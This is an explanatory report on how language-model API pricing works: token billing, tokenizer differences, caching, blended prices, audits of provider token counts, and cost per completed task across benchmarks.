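# Comparing language models on capability and cost: why buyers have no standard metric

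## What a buyer of language-model access is comparing

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and writes a reply. The strongest models need more computing equipment than most organisations own, so an organisation that wants one usually buys access. Its software sends requests over the internet to a company that runs the model and charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Sellers advertise a price per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and scores on tests of ability, but neither figure means the same thing from one seller to the next. Buyers also have many models to compare. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a ranking from a firm that tests AI models, compared more than 250 in November 2026.

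### How a request becomes a bill

A firm might want to summarize 10,000 contracts and check each against its own rules on matters such as liability and renewal. Its software sends one request per contract, containing the contract's text and a standing set of instructions. A program called a tokenizer splits each request into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 English words, so a 6,000-word contract is about 8,000 tokens. The ratio varies with the language and with the model, because different models use different tokenizers.

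The model reads this input and then writes its output, one token after another. Many current models first write reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem, and then write the answer. OpenAI bills the reasoning tokens as output although the customer never sees them, and Google likewise sets one output price "including thinking tokens". In a sample usage record from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the visible answer. A request can reach its length limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays but receives no answer.

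Much of the firm's input is repeated, since the same instructions, say 2,000 tokens, go out with each of the 10,000 contracts. A provider can store text it has already processed and reuse it, and it bills this cached input at a lower rate. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list of November 2026, cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale, costs a twentieth of fresh input. Putting text into the cache costs extra, and the terms differ between sellers. OpenAI charges 25% on top of the input price for thirty minutes of storage, while Anthropic charges the same surcharge for five minutes, according to its *Pricing* of October 2026. Google charges for storage by the hour.

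The basic bill is a sum over the three categories, as OpenAI sets out in its rate card for business customers:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose that the model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 600-token answer for each contract. At the standard prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, one contract then costs about 21 cents:

| What the firm pays for | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
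|---|---|---|---|
| Contract text (input) | 8,000 | $8.00 | $0.0640 |
| Instructions (cached input) | 2,000 | $0.40 | $0.0008 |
| Reasoning (output) | 3,000 | $40.00 | $0.1200 |
| Visible answer (output) | 600 | $40.00 | $0.0240 |
| Total | | | $0.2088 |

Processing all 10,000 contracts costs $2,088, plus two cents each time the firm caches the instructions for half an hour. Reasoning makes up more than half of the total. The firm can count its input in advance, but it can only guess how much the model will reason.

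### Who makes the model and who runs it

A developer trains a model, a host runs it on its own machines for customers, and a provider is any company that sells access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both developers and hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* instead calls the developer the "model creator" and uses "provider" only for companies that host models.

The distinction matters most for open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so any host can run it and sell access. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 14 providers for a single model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with different prices and performance.

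A model with unpublished parameters can have several sellers too. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic's Claude models on their cloud platforms and bill customers themselves, and OpenAI warns that its models may be priced differently through Amazon than when bought directly. The billing unit also changes when a customer buys from Anthropic through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace. Anthropic converts the token charges into "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each, and the cloud bill shows them as a single line.

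### The model and the product sold under its name

The name on a price list only loosely identifies what the customer gets. In OpenAI's chat product for businesses, "GPT-6" is GPT-6 Sol, while "GPT-6 Pro" is GPT-6 Astra, a different model that costs five times as much per token. One name can also cover successive versions. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026 and an updated model under the same name in July. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, the July version scored 50 points, 10 more than the April version. A buyer comparing "DeepSeek V4 Flash" with a rival model in August needed to know which version the host was running.

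Buyers also have to consider the effort level, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's description of that model, lists five levels from "low" to "max". A higher level does not change the price per token, but it usually increases the number of tokens. It also affects the quality of the answers enough to reorder a ranking. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the first two places at its "max" and "xhigh" levels. GPT-6.2 Astra at "max" came next, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at "high". Which of the two models is stronger therefore depends on the settings, and the settings have no common scale. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, accepts either a label such as "high" or a maximum number of reasoning tokens, because developers control reasoning in these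 two ways.

Tools add to the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches and bill the retrieved text as input. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches for its current models after a free monthly allowance, and one request may trigger several searches. Tools also add input tokens before the model uses them. Anthropic's computer-use tools add about 4,500 to a request.

The price also depends on speed. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 if the customer can wait for OpenAI to process the work in a batch, $40 at the standard rate and $120 in the "Ultrafast" mode. The firm with the contracts can probably wait overnight, so it would look at the batch price, while a firm that needs an answer during a client's telephone call would look at the standard or Ultrafast price for nominally the same model.

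These are all list prices, meaning published prices before any discount. Large customers negotiate their own prices, and some published prices have an end date. For example, Google's input and output prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash double on 1 January 2027.

### Benchmarks and harnesses

Price is the easier half of the comparison. For ability, sellers point to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark for contract work might contain a question like this one, invented for illustration:

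*Clause 4 limits the supplier's liability to twice the annual fee. Schedule 2 sets the fee at $15,000 a month. What is the limit?*

The right answer is $360,000. The benchmark's score is typically the share of such questions that the model gets right.

The tester still has to decide how to put the question to the model. The tester may paste in only the two relevant sentences, or the whole contract with the clauses forty pages apart, and may allow a calculator, set a time limit, or let the model try again. If a program marks the answers by looking only for the characters "$360,000", a model that writes "360 thousand dollars" fails. The prompts, tools, time limits and retry rules make up the harness. Customers also use the model through a harness, but it is seldom the one used in the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who tests an agent, a model that uses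 tools to carry out a job in many steps, is testing "the harness and the model working together".

Retry rules alone can change a score a lot, because models do not give the same answer every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. If the tester requires three successes out of three, the agent passes about 42% of the time (0.75³). If one success in three is enough, the same arithmetic gives 98% (1 − 0.25³). Both numbers describe the same agent, so a buyer learns very little from either one without the retry rule. The firm with the contracts cares about something close to the first-attempt success rate, because it has no answer key for picking the one good reply out of three and each failed attempt costs it money.

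Testers do not agree on terminology. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, uses "evaluation" for a single set of test tasks. It adds that others often call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. A model can also score high because its training data included the test questions.

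### What a standard metric would consist of

Electricity buyers have a standard unit, which buyers of language-model access lack. A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, and it is the same from every supplier. Grid operators keep voltage and frequency within set limits, so the quality of the power is known. A meter records the amount used, and a public authority sets the standards for meters. A household changing supplier can therefore compare tariffs without having to compare the electricity itself.

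Here, a standard metric has four parts: a unit of quantity, a grade of quality, a procedure for measuring both, and a body that others trust to apply it. If there is no grade, a seller can deliver something worse at the same price. The grade also depends on an agreed procedure, because otherwise each seller could set it with its own test.

For language models, the token can serve as the unit, though different tokenizers divide text differently. Benchmark scores can serve as the grade, as can indexes that combine them, some of which are aimed at particular professions. The Legal Index in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* may represent legal work in general fairly, but it is a poor match for the firm with the contracts, whose job is nearly all reading. The index gives 30% of its weight to recall of statutes, doctrines and procedure, and 10% to reading across long documents,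 a category that includes contracts, case law and court filings. Artificial Analysis cautions that its indexes may not apply directly to every use.

Under the procedures in NAAIMES, testers should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts and settings according to what they want to learn. They should adapt the prompt to a model if they want to see it at its best, but keep the prompt the same if they want to compare models under identical conditions. Two careful testers can therefore follow the procedures and publish different scores for the same model.

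Of the things a standard metric needs, a trusted body to set it is the least developed. The obvious candidate in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), is voluntary and describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a method for each organisation to build an assessment that suits its own goals. The firm could use such a method to test models on its own contracts, but the result would be of little use to another firm, and sellers could not put it on a price list.

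### Three offers for 10,000 contracts

The firm is comparing three offers. The firm and the offers are invented, but the prices are real and date from the second half of 2026. Offer A uses the standard prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Offer B uses those of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-range model. Offer C uses the prices that the news article *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives for DeepSeek's larger open-weight model.

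| Offer | What it is | Input | Cached input | Output | Bill for 10,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A leading model, direct from its developer | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2,088 |
| B | A mid-range model, direct from another developer | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $524 |
| C | An open-weight model from an independent host | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $249 |

Prices are in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the bill if every model uses the token counts in the worked bill above, excluding the cost of filling the cache. On that assumption, A costs eight times as much as C. If the firm accepts batch processing from B at half price, B's bill drops to $262, nearly the same as C's.

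The assumption is almost certainly false, because the three models split the same contract into different numbers of tokens and reason at different lengths. The sellers' claims about quality are also hard to compare. A's seller advertises a score on a general science exam, B's seller advertises a score on legal questions, and C's host advertises a programming score that the developer obtained on its own machines. None of them has tested a model on contracts like the firm's. A missed liability clause could cost the firm more than the highest of the three bills, so the model with the lowest bill may end up costing the most. The firm wants to know which model will produce 10,000 reliable summaries and checks for the least money.

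## Why a price per token is not a common price

Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, so two sellers that both charge $5 per million tokens can bill different amounts for the same text. Sellers' other billing rules also differ, and customers have few ways to check how many tokens they pay for.

### How a tokenizer is built

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, name byte-pair encoding as the most common way to build a tokenizer. A program splits a large sample of text into single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and merges them into one new piece. It repeats the count and the merge until the list of pieces, called the vocabulary, reaches the size the developer wants.

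Suppose that the sample contains only the word "fee" five times, "fees" three times and "free" twice:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "fee" | "fees" | "free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | f·e·e | f·e·e·s | f·r·e·e |
| First | e + e | 10 | f·ee | f·ee·s | f·r·ee |
| Second | f + ee | 8 | fee | fee·s | f·r·ee |
| Third | fee + s | 3 | fee | fees | f·r·ee |

If the developer stops here, "fees" is one token and "free" is three. A second developer's sample might contain "free" eight times and "fee" twice. Three merges then make "free" a single token, while "fees" is still three: f, ee and s. The single letters count as tokens because tokenizers generally keep single characters in the vocabulary. A contract that uses the word "fees" often would cost more to process with the second tokenizer, even at the same price per token.

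Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces. Text that was rare in the developer's sample, such as an unusual programming language or a less common script, needs more tokens than text of the same length that resembles the sample. A larger vocabulary usually lowers the token count because it includes more long pieces.

### How far the counts differ

Developers sometimes change tokenizers between versions of a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6, depending on the content. The price per token stayed the same. An outside test summarized by daily.dev found 1.29 to 1.47 times as many tokens for English and code, but only 1.01 times as many for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) found that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except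 on short prompts, for OpenRouter customers who had moved from the old model to the new one.

The gaps between developers can be larger. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 test by Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, ran identical texts through several tokenizers. One file of TypeScript, a programming language common on websites, came to 681 tokens with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, 718 with xAI's Grok 4.5, 788 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 1,178 with Anthropic's newer tokenizer. The 73% gap between the lowest and highest counts comes from this single file, and Playcode puts the gap for English prose at about 40%. The counts are probably reliable, since they come from the developers' own counting services or, in OpenAI's case, its published tokenizer. When Playcode sent real requests to three GPT models, the counts in OpenAI's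 usage records matched those from the published tokenizer exactly.

Playcode's comparison of Anthropic's older and newer tokenizers shows how much the increase depends on the text:

| Sample | Characters | Tokens, older tokenizer | Tokens, newer tokenizer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 2,115 | 476 | 636 | 34% |
| Web page (HTML) | 3,195 | 1,131 | 1,302 | 15% |
| Python code | 2,251 | 831 | 1,022 | 23% |
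| TypeScript code | 2,888 | 898 | 1,178 | 31% |
| Rust code | 2,924 | 1,019 | 1,312 | 29% |
| Tool description (JSON) | 9,948 | 2,631 | 3,306 | 26% |

Playcode's instructions for its own agent grew by 39%, more than the top of the range Anthropic gave for Opus 4.7.

The number of characters per token varies more between languages than between kinds of code. With the older Anthropic tokenizer, a Chinese passage of 379 characters came to 435 tokens, while English prose averaged 4.4 characters per token. The Chinese text therefore needed five times as many tokens per character. That ratio overstates the difference in cost, because a Chinese character carries far more meaning than a Latin letter.

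### From price per token to price per character

A buyer can remove the effect of the tokenizer by converting the price:

price per million characters = price per million tokens × (tokens in a sample ÷ characters in the sample)

Claude Opus 4.8, which has the newer tokenizer, costs $5 per million input tokens. GPT-5.5 costs the same, according to the October 2026 prices in *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data. For Playcode's TypeScript file, GPT-5.5 costs $1.18 per million characters (5 × 681 ÷ 2,888) and Opus 4.8 costs $2.04. Opus 4.6, which has the same token price but the older tokenizer, costs $1.55.

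The result applies to one model and one kind of text. On English prose, Opus 4.8 costs $1.50 per million characters, a quarter less than on TypeScript, so a seller could not quote one price per character that matched its price per token. The firm with the contracts would have to run a sample of its own documents through each seller's tokenizer and count the tokens. If the model in Offer B used 30% more tokens throughout than the worked bill assumed, the bill would rise from $524 to $681.

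Converting tokens to characters is less useful for output than for input. Models write different answers to the same prompt, and buyers cannot count the characters in reasoning that a provider hides.

### The other lines on the bill

Storing text in the cache costs extra, so the saving depends on how often the customer reuses it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. On a model where reading from the cache costs a tenth of the input price, sending the same text twice costs 2 times the input price without caching, 1.35 times with five-minute storage and 2.1 times with one-hour storage. One-hour storage saves money only from the third use, when the total is 2.2 times the input price, compared with 3 times without caching.

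The discount for reading cached input varies even among one developer's models. Anthropic charges a fortieth of the input price on Claude Fable 5.2, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a tenth on its other current models, except a few closely related to Fable. The rates also change over time. Cached input on Sonnet 5.5, the model in Offer B, now costs $0.10 per million tokens, down from the $0.20 that Sourati and colleagues recorded on 6 October 2026. This takes $2 off the firm's bill of $524.

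These multipliers combine with others. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* halves the rates for batch processing, including those for the cache. Customers who require processing in the United States pay Anthropic 10% more. A million input tokens on Sonnet 5.5, listed at $2, can therefore cost as little as $0.05 if the model reads them from the cache in a batch, or as much as $4.40 if the customer stores them in the cache for an hour and requires processing in the United States.

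Some sellers charge more for long requests. In October 2025 Anthropic billed an entire request at higher rates once its input passed 200,000 tokens, so one extra token could raise the price of all the others. By October 2026 Anthropic had dropped the surcharge for most Claude models, according to MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026), but Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, cost five times as much on prompts over 100,000 tokens. A prompt of 99,000 tokens cost about 1 cent and one of 101,000 tokens about 5 cents. Whether a text passes the limit can also depend on the tokenizer. A long contract that comes to 90,000 tokens with one tokenizer and 120,000 with another would be charged the higher rate only with the second.

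Like web searches, some other services carry charges that are not based on tokens. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour to run agents for customers, on top of the token charges. In August 2025 it charged $0.05 per hour for running code, after a free daily allowance. MetaCTO reports that the instructions that come with tools take up 286 input tokens on the newest Claude models, down from 497 on an earlier generation.

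Reasoning tokens have no separate price, but the number a model uses affects the cost of a task more than most of the rules above do.

### Blended prices

Comparison sites often reduce the price list to a blended price, an average weighted by an assumed mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis assumes seven cached and two uncached input tokens for every output token. It previously assumed three input tokens for every output token and ignored caching.

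The choice of weights can decide which model looks cheaper. Take two invented models:

| | Cached input | Input | Output | Blended at 7:2:1 | Blended at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | $0.50 | $5.00 | $20.00 | $3.35 | $8.75 |
| Model Y | $1.50 | $3.00 | $20.00 | $3.65 | $7.25 |

For Model X, the newer formula gives (7 × 0.50 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 20) ÷ 10 = $3.35, and the older one gives (3 × 5 + 1 × 20) ÷ 4 = $8.75. At the same token prices, X is cheaper than Y under the newer weights but more expensive under the older ones.

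The two sets of weights describe different kinds of work, so neither is wrong. X costs $1 less than Y per million cached tokens and $2 more per million fresh ones, so X is cheaper whenever a customer uses more than twice as much cached input as fresh input. An agent that resends its whole history at every step of a long job will usually exceed that ratio. The firm with the contracts has 2,000 cached and 8,000 fresh tokens per request, and it would pay 11.3 cents per contract for X and 9.9 cents for Y. It can calculate these costs from its own token counts without a blended price.

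A blended price does not correct for tokenizers either. Artificial Analysis generally leaves prices in each model's own tokens. It did convert speeds, by counting every model's output with one OpenAI tokenizer, until it changed its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* on 3 November 2026. It now uses the output counts each provider reports, and counts from the response text only if a provider reports none. The change brings its counts closer to what customers pay for, but makes speeds harder to compare. If two models each wrote Playcode's TypeScript file in ten seconds, the one with OpenAI's tokenizer would score 68 tokens per second and the one with Anthropic's newer tokenizer would score 118.

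### What the usage record leaves out

Providers report the tokens they bill in a usage record that accompanies each response. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five quantities that can affect the charge: freshly processed input, input read from the cache, text written to the cache, reasoning, and the output the customer receives. Some records lack some of these fields, and fields with similar names can stand for different quantities.

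Anthropic's input-token field excludes tokens written to or read from the cache, so a customer has to add three fields to get the total input. Other records include cached tokens in the input count. A contract with 8,000 fresh and 2,000 cached tokens appears as 8,000 input tokens in Anthropic's record and 10,000 in the others. Accounting software that charged all 10,000 at the full rate and then added the cached tokens again would overstate the input cost of Offer A by a quarter.

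Missing fields can also change the result of research. Sourati and colleagues ran seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks and calculated the cost of each task. The records for the GPT models included how much input came from the cache. Those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash had no such field, and the Claude runs recorded no cache use, so the researchers priced all input for these models at the full rate, which gave only an upper bound on the cost. At that rate, giving the agent a prepared description of the data appeared to raise the cost of Gemini and GLM by 14%. When the researchers assumed instead that all repeated input came from the cache, it lowered the cost by 7%.

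Where the fields exist, a customer can at least check the arithmetic. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) did this for ten gateways, companies that resell access to other developers' models. The researchers sent each gateway the same kind of requests for OpenAI's GPT-4o, multiplied the reported tokens by the published prices, and compared the result with the charge. Eight bills matched, one was 7.6% too high, and one was 62.8% too high, at $11.09 instead of $6.81. Seven of the ten gateways showed no cached tokens, although nearly half the input came from the cache when the researchers bought directly from OpenAI. Customers of those seven would not get the savings that a blended price with 70% cached tokens assumes.

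For one of the eight matching bills, the gateway reported 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 for OpenAI's own service. The charge agreed with the gateway's count, but this check does not show whether the gateway delivered longer answers, ran a different model or reported too many tokens.

### Can a customer verify the count?

Input is the easiest part of a bill to verify, because the customer has the text. If the developer publishes its tokenizer, as OpenAI did for the models in Playcode's test, anyone can repeat the count. Anthropic instead offers a counting service, which lets customers predict their bills but leaves them relying on Anthropic's own count. The programmer Simon Willison used the service to build a public tool for comparing Claude models, described in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026).

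The token count of visible output is harder to check, even with a published tokenizer, because different tokens can produce the same text. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the customer would see the same word.

They argue that billing by the token gives providers a reason to overreport tokens. Providers earn revenue by the token, while customers benefit from the text and can't see which tokens the model produced. Competition can strengthen the temptation. A provider that cuts its price per token by 20% and reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) but looks cheaper than an honest rival.

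Making providers disclose how probable each token was could help customers challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In tests on 600 prompts, a simple procedure overcharged by up to 11.2% on a small Llama model when the model could choose fairly improbable tokens, but by only 0.28% when it was limited to more probable ones. The experiment shows that providers could profit from cheating, but it did not examine whether any of them do.

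The same researchers prove that the incentive disappears only if the price depends on the characters in the text. If one split of "Damascus" earned more than another, a provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. Every split must therefore cost the same, including the split into eight single letters, so the word's price must be the sum of the prices of its letters. Providers' profits would then be uneven, because their computing costs would still depend on the number of tokens. Charging by the character would also not solve the problem for reasoning that the customer cannot see.

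**Audits of visible text.** If prices stay per token, a trusted outsider could test the counts. In the method of Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, an auditor sends prompts to the provider and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer it gets back. The difference between the reported and the estimated count, E, updates a running score M, which starts at 1:

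new M = old M × (1 + λE)

λ sets how much weight each answer carries. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and the score does not tend to grow, but steady overcounting makes it multiply. The auditor raises an alarm when M passes 20, which keeps the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%. In the experiments, the test detected dishonest reporting within about 70 answers. It requires the model's probabilities for each next token, which an auditor can compute for an open-weight model but would have to get from the developer of a closed one. Because the test measures the provider's average conduct, it cannot show that a particular bill is correct.

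To make hidden reasoning auditable, *CoIn* (2025) proposes that the provider turn each hidden reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint and lock the fingerprints into a hash tree, which exposes later changes. An auditor opens a small part of the tree to check the claimed number of tokens. A small neural network then scores whether the hidden material is relevant to the answer, which is meant to catch padding with unrelated text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The auditor can question a reported count that is far from the estimate, but the estimate cannot establish the actual count, because a model may reason briefly or at length before giving the same answer.

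*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three audits and found that a dishonest provider could get past each of them, because the provider supplies or influences the evidence the auditor examines. The largest undetected overcount, against *CoIn*, averaged 1,469%, enough to turn an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. These audits may still catch careless or crude overbilling, but a clean result is weak evidence that a provider is honest.

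A provider can report token counts truthfully and still raise the bill by secretly making the model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this that needs only the responses. They ask each question twice, once with an added request that makes the answer longer, and measure how much the answer grows. An answer that the provider has already stretched grows much less. In controlled trials, the test raised false alarms less than 2% of the time on average. It flagged seven of 15 third-party services that sold access to GPT models. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as proof of manipulation, since they could not see how any of the services worked. The test also assumes that all billed output is visible, so it does not cover hidden reasoning.

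Du and colleagues propose making bills verifiable with evidence collected while the work is done. The customer signs an authorization that limits models, calls and spending. Each company that handles a request then signs a record of passing it on, and the auditor matches every request that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt. This catches a reseller that charges twice for one call and leaves out another, which would keep the total number of calls correct. The provider ties the token count to the computation either by running the model inside protected hardware that certifies which program is running, or by supplying a cryptographic proof.

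In a test on five models, the version with signed receipts kept throughput between 94% and 107% of normal and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. The auditor also rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for signed receipts. The scheme needs providers and resellers to cooperate, and the firm with the contracts cannot force a seller to take part.

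## The cost of a completed task

Even a correct token count shows what an attempt cost only after it has run. To compare offers, a buyer needs the cost per task, which is the average bill for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The calculation is the same as for a single request, plus any charges for cache storage and tools, with each quantity averaged over attempts. It includes every request in an attempt, and an agent may make hundreds. The provider sets the prices, but the quantities depend on the model, its settings and the task. Cost per success, by contrast, is the expected spending to obtain one correct result, including the failed attempts.

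### When cheaper tokens make a dearer task

A model with low token prices can cost more per task if it writes enough. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, asked ten large models to examine or edit the parameters of much smaller ones, for example to remove a hidden behaviour or teach a small model to write database queries. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with low token prices, wrote 234,000 output tokens per run, about ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its runs cost $0.83 on average, and Sol's cost $0.61. On a scale where 100 is a perfect result, Qwen scored 7.5 and Sol 51.0. The two models ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the gap.

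The cheapest runs in the same experiment cost little partly because the models stopped early. Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.03 per run, but it returned the small model unchanged in 67% of the runs that required an edit.

A model that uses fewer tokens can also cost more. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model attempted each task eight times. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol but cost $234.63 per attempt, compared with $52.12 for Sol. Astra scored 44.2% and Sol 41.2%, on a scale where 0% means no improvement on the starting solution and 100% is the estimated best attainable result. The difference between their scores is well within the margin of error.

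Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested four models on 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts and scans. Astra used about a third as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and still cost slightly more. All four models cost more than $75 per attempt on OWE-Bench's longer tasks, and the order of the bills changed:

| Model | OWE-Bench, cost per attempt | OWE-Bench score | MKA, cost per task | MKA score |
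|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $105.08 | 54.6% | $35.28 | 56.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $234.63 | 44.2% | $6.03 | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $75.70 | 41.6% | $10.29 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $195.51 | 32.8% | $5.63 | 54.3% |

The MKA score is the weighted share of the harder marking criteria that a model met. Fable cost less than half as much as Astra on the engineering tasks and nearly six times as much on the professional ones. It used 2.4 times as many tokens as Astra on OWE-Bench and almost 17 times as many on MKA. The cost order of Opus and Carbon also reversed between the two kinds of task. Buyers therefore cannot assume that the cheaper of two models for one kind of work will also be cheaper for another.

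The scores warrant some caution because Singh and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, which develops Carbon, and ran each model only once per task. Fable's lead over Carbon was within statistical noise, and Fable cost 6.3 times as much.

The costs in OWE-Bench also leave out hardware. Seven of its tasks give the agent a graphics processor for the whole run. Carbon used it for almost 13 hours per attempt on these tasks, while Inkling, the weakest model, used it for less than an hour. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the processor would add $38 to an attempt by Carbon and less than $3 to one by Inkling.

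A price cut does not always lower the cost per task. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's tests, although Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Conversely, Anthropic's Mythos might cost five times as much per token as Opus, but it made up much of the difference by solving the same problems with fewer tokens, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

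*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Buyers who stay at one level of performance have benefited from this fall, but those who always move to the newest leading model may not.

### Effort levels and time limits

A model's cost per task can vary with its effort setting. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 5.5 through its Intelligence Index at several effort levels. The model scored 35 points at $0.98 per task on "low" and 58 points at $10.04 per task on "max". The settings form a curve of score against cost, and a buyer has to compare whole curves. GPT-6.1 Sol at "max" scored 55 points at $1.27 per task, beating Opus at "low" by 20 points for 29 cents more. Turning down the effort of the strongest model is therefore not necessarily the best way to save money.

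More reasoning may also improve results very little. Moreira and Lumburovska ran Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, the cost fell from $0.83 to $0.18 and the score from 7.5 to 4.1, though the difference in score was barely distinguishable from chance.

Time limits have a similar effect. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits ranging from 1/128 of the full time to all of it, and every model scored higher with more time. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at limits of up to an eighth of the full time. The two were tied at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

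At budgets from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt, Sol scored highest of the six models. Below that range, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest. A full-length DeepSeek run cost about $1.40 and scored 12.4%. On the same budget, Sol could work for only 1/32 of the limit but scored 14.7%.

The time limit can affect the score even when the model doesn't reach it. Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher when told it had eight hours to design the aircraft instead of four, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus had apparently adjusted its work to the stated deadline. A published cost and score therefore apply only to the time limit used in the test.

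The tools in the harness also affect the cost of a completed task. When Singh and colleagues removed Carbon's tool for viewing images but kept its tools for running code, the model tried workarounds such as redrawing pictures out of text characters. It used 85% more input tokens and 40% more output tokens, and its score fell by 6 points.

Results also differ between attempts under identical conditions. On OWE-Bench, the best of eight attempts at a task beat the average attempt by 14 to 18 points for the seven strongest models. A buyer cannot tell from an average such as $52.12 how much a single bill may differ from it, and experiments with one run per task cannot measure that variation.

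### Cost per success

Suppose that a buyer checks every result and tries again until one is correct. An attempt costs *c*, a check costs *v*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, whatever happened before. The buyer always pays for the first attempt and its check. With probability 1 − *s* the attempt fails, and the buyer is back at the start with the same expected spending, *E*, still ahead:

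E = (c + v) + (1 − s) × E

Solving for *E* gives the cost per success:

E = (c + v) ÷ s

If checking is free, a model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.00 per success, the same as one that costs $0.90 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. If each check costs $2, the first model costs $5.00 per success and the second $3.22, because the buyer needs an average of two checks per success with the first model and 1.1 with the second.

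The attempts don't all have to cost the same, since *c* can be an average over successes and failures. Two models with the same cost per success can still differ in how predictable they are. The model that succeeds half the time needs four or more attempts on one job in eight (0.5³), while the model that succeeds 90% of the time needs that many on one job in a thousand (0.1³).

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio without a charge for checking. It divides a model's average cost on a problem by its success rate on that problem, and compares the result with the cost of hiring a human expert. Leaving out the charge for checking makes sense for a benchmark with an answer key, but most buyers have no such key.

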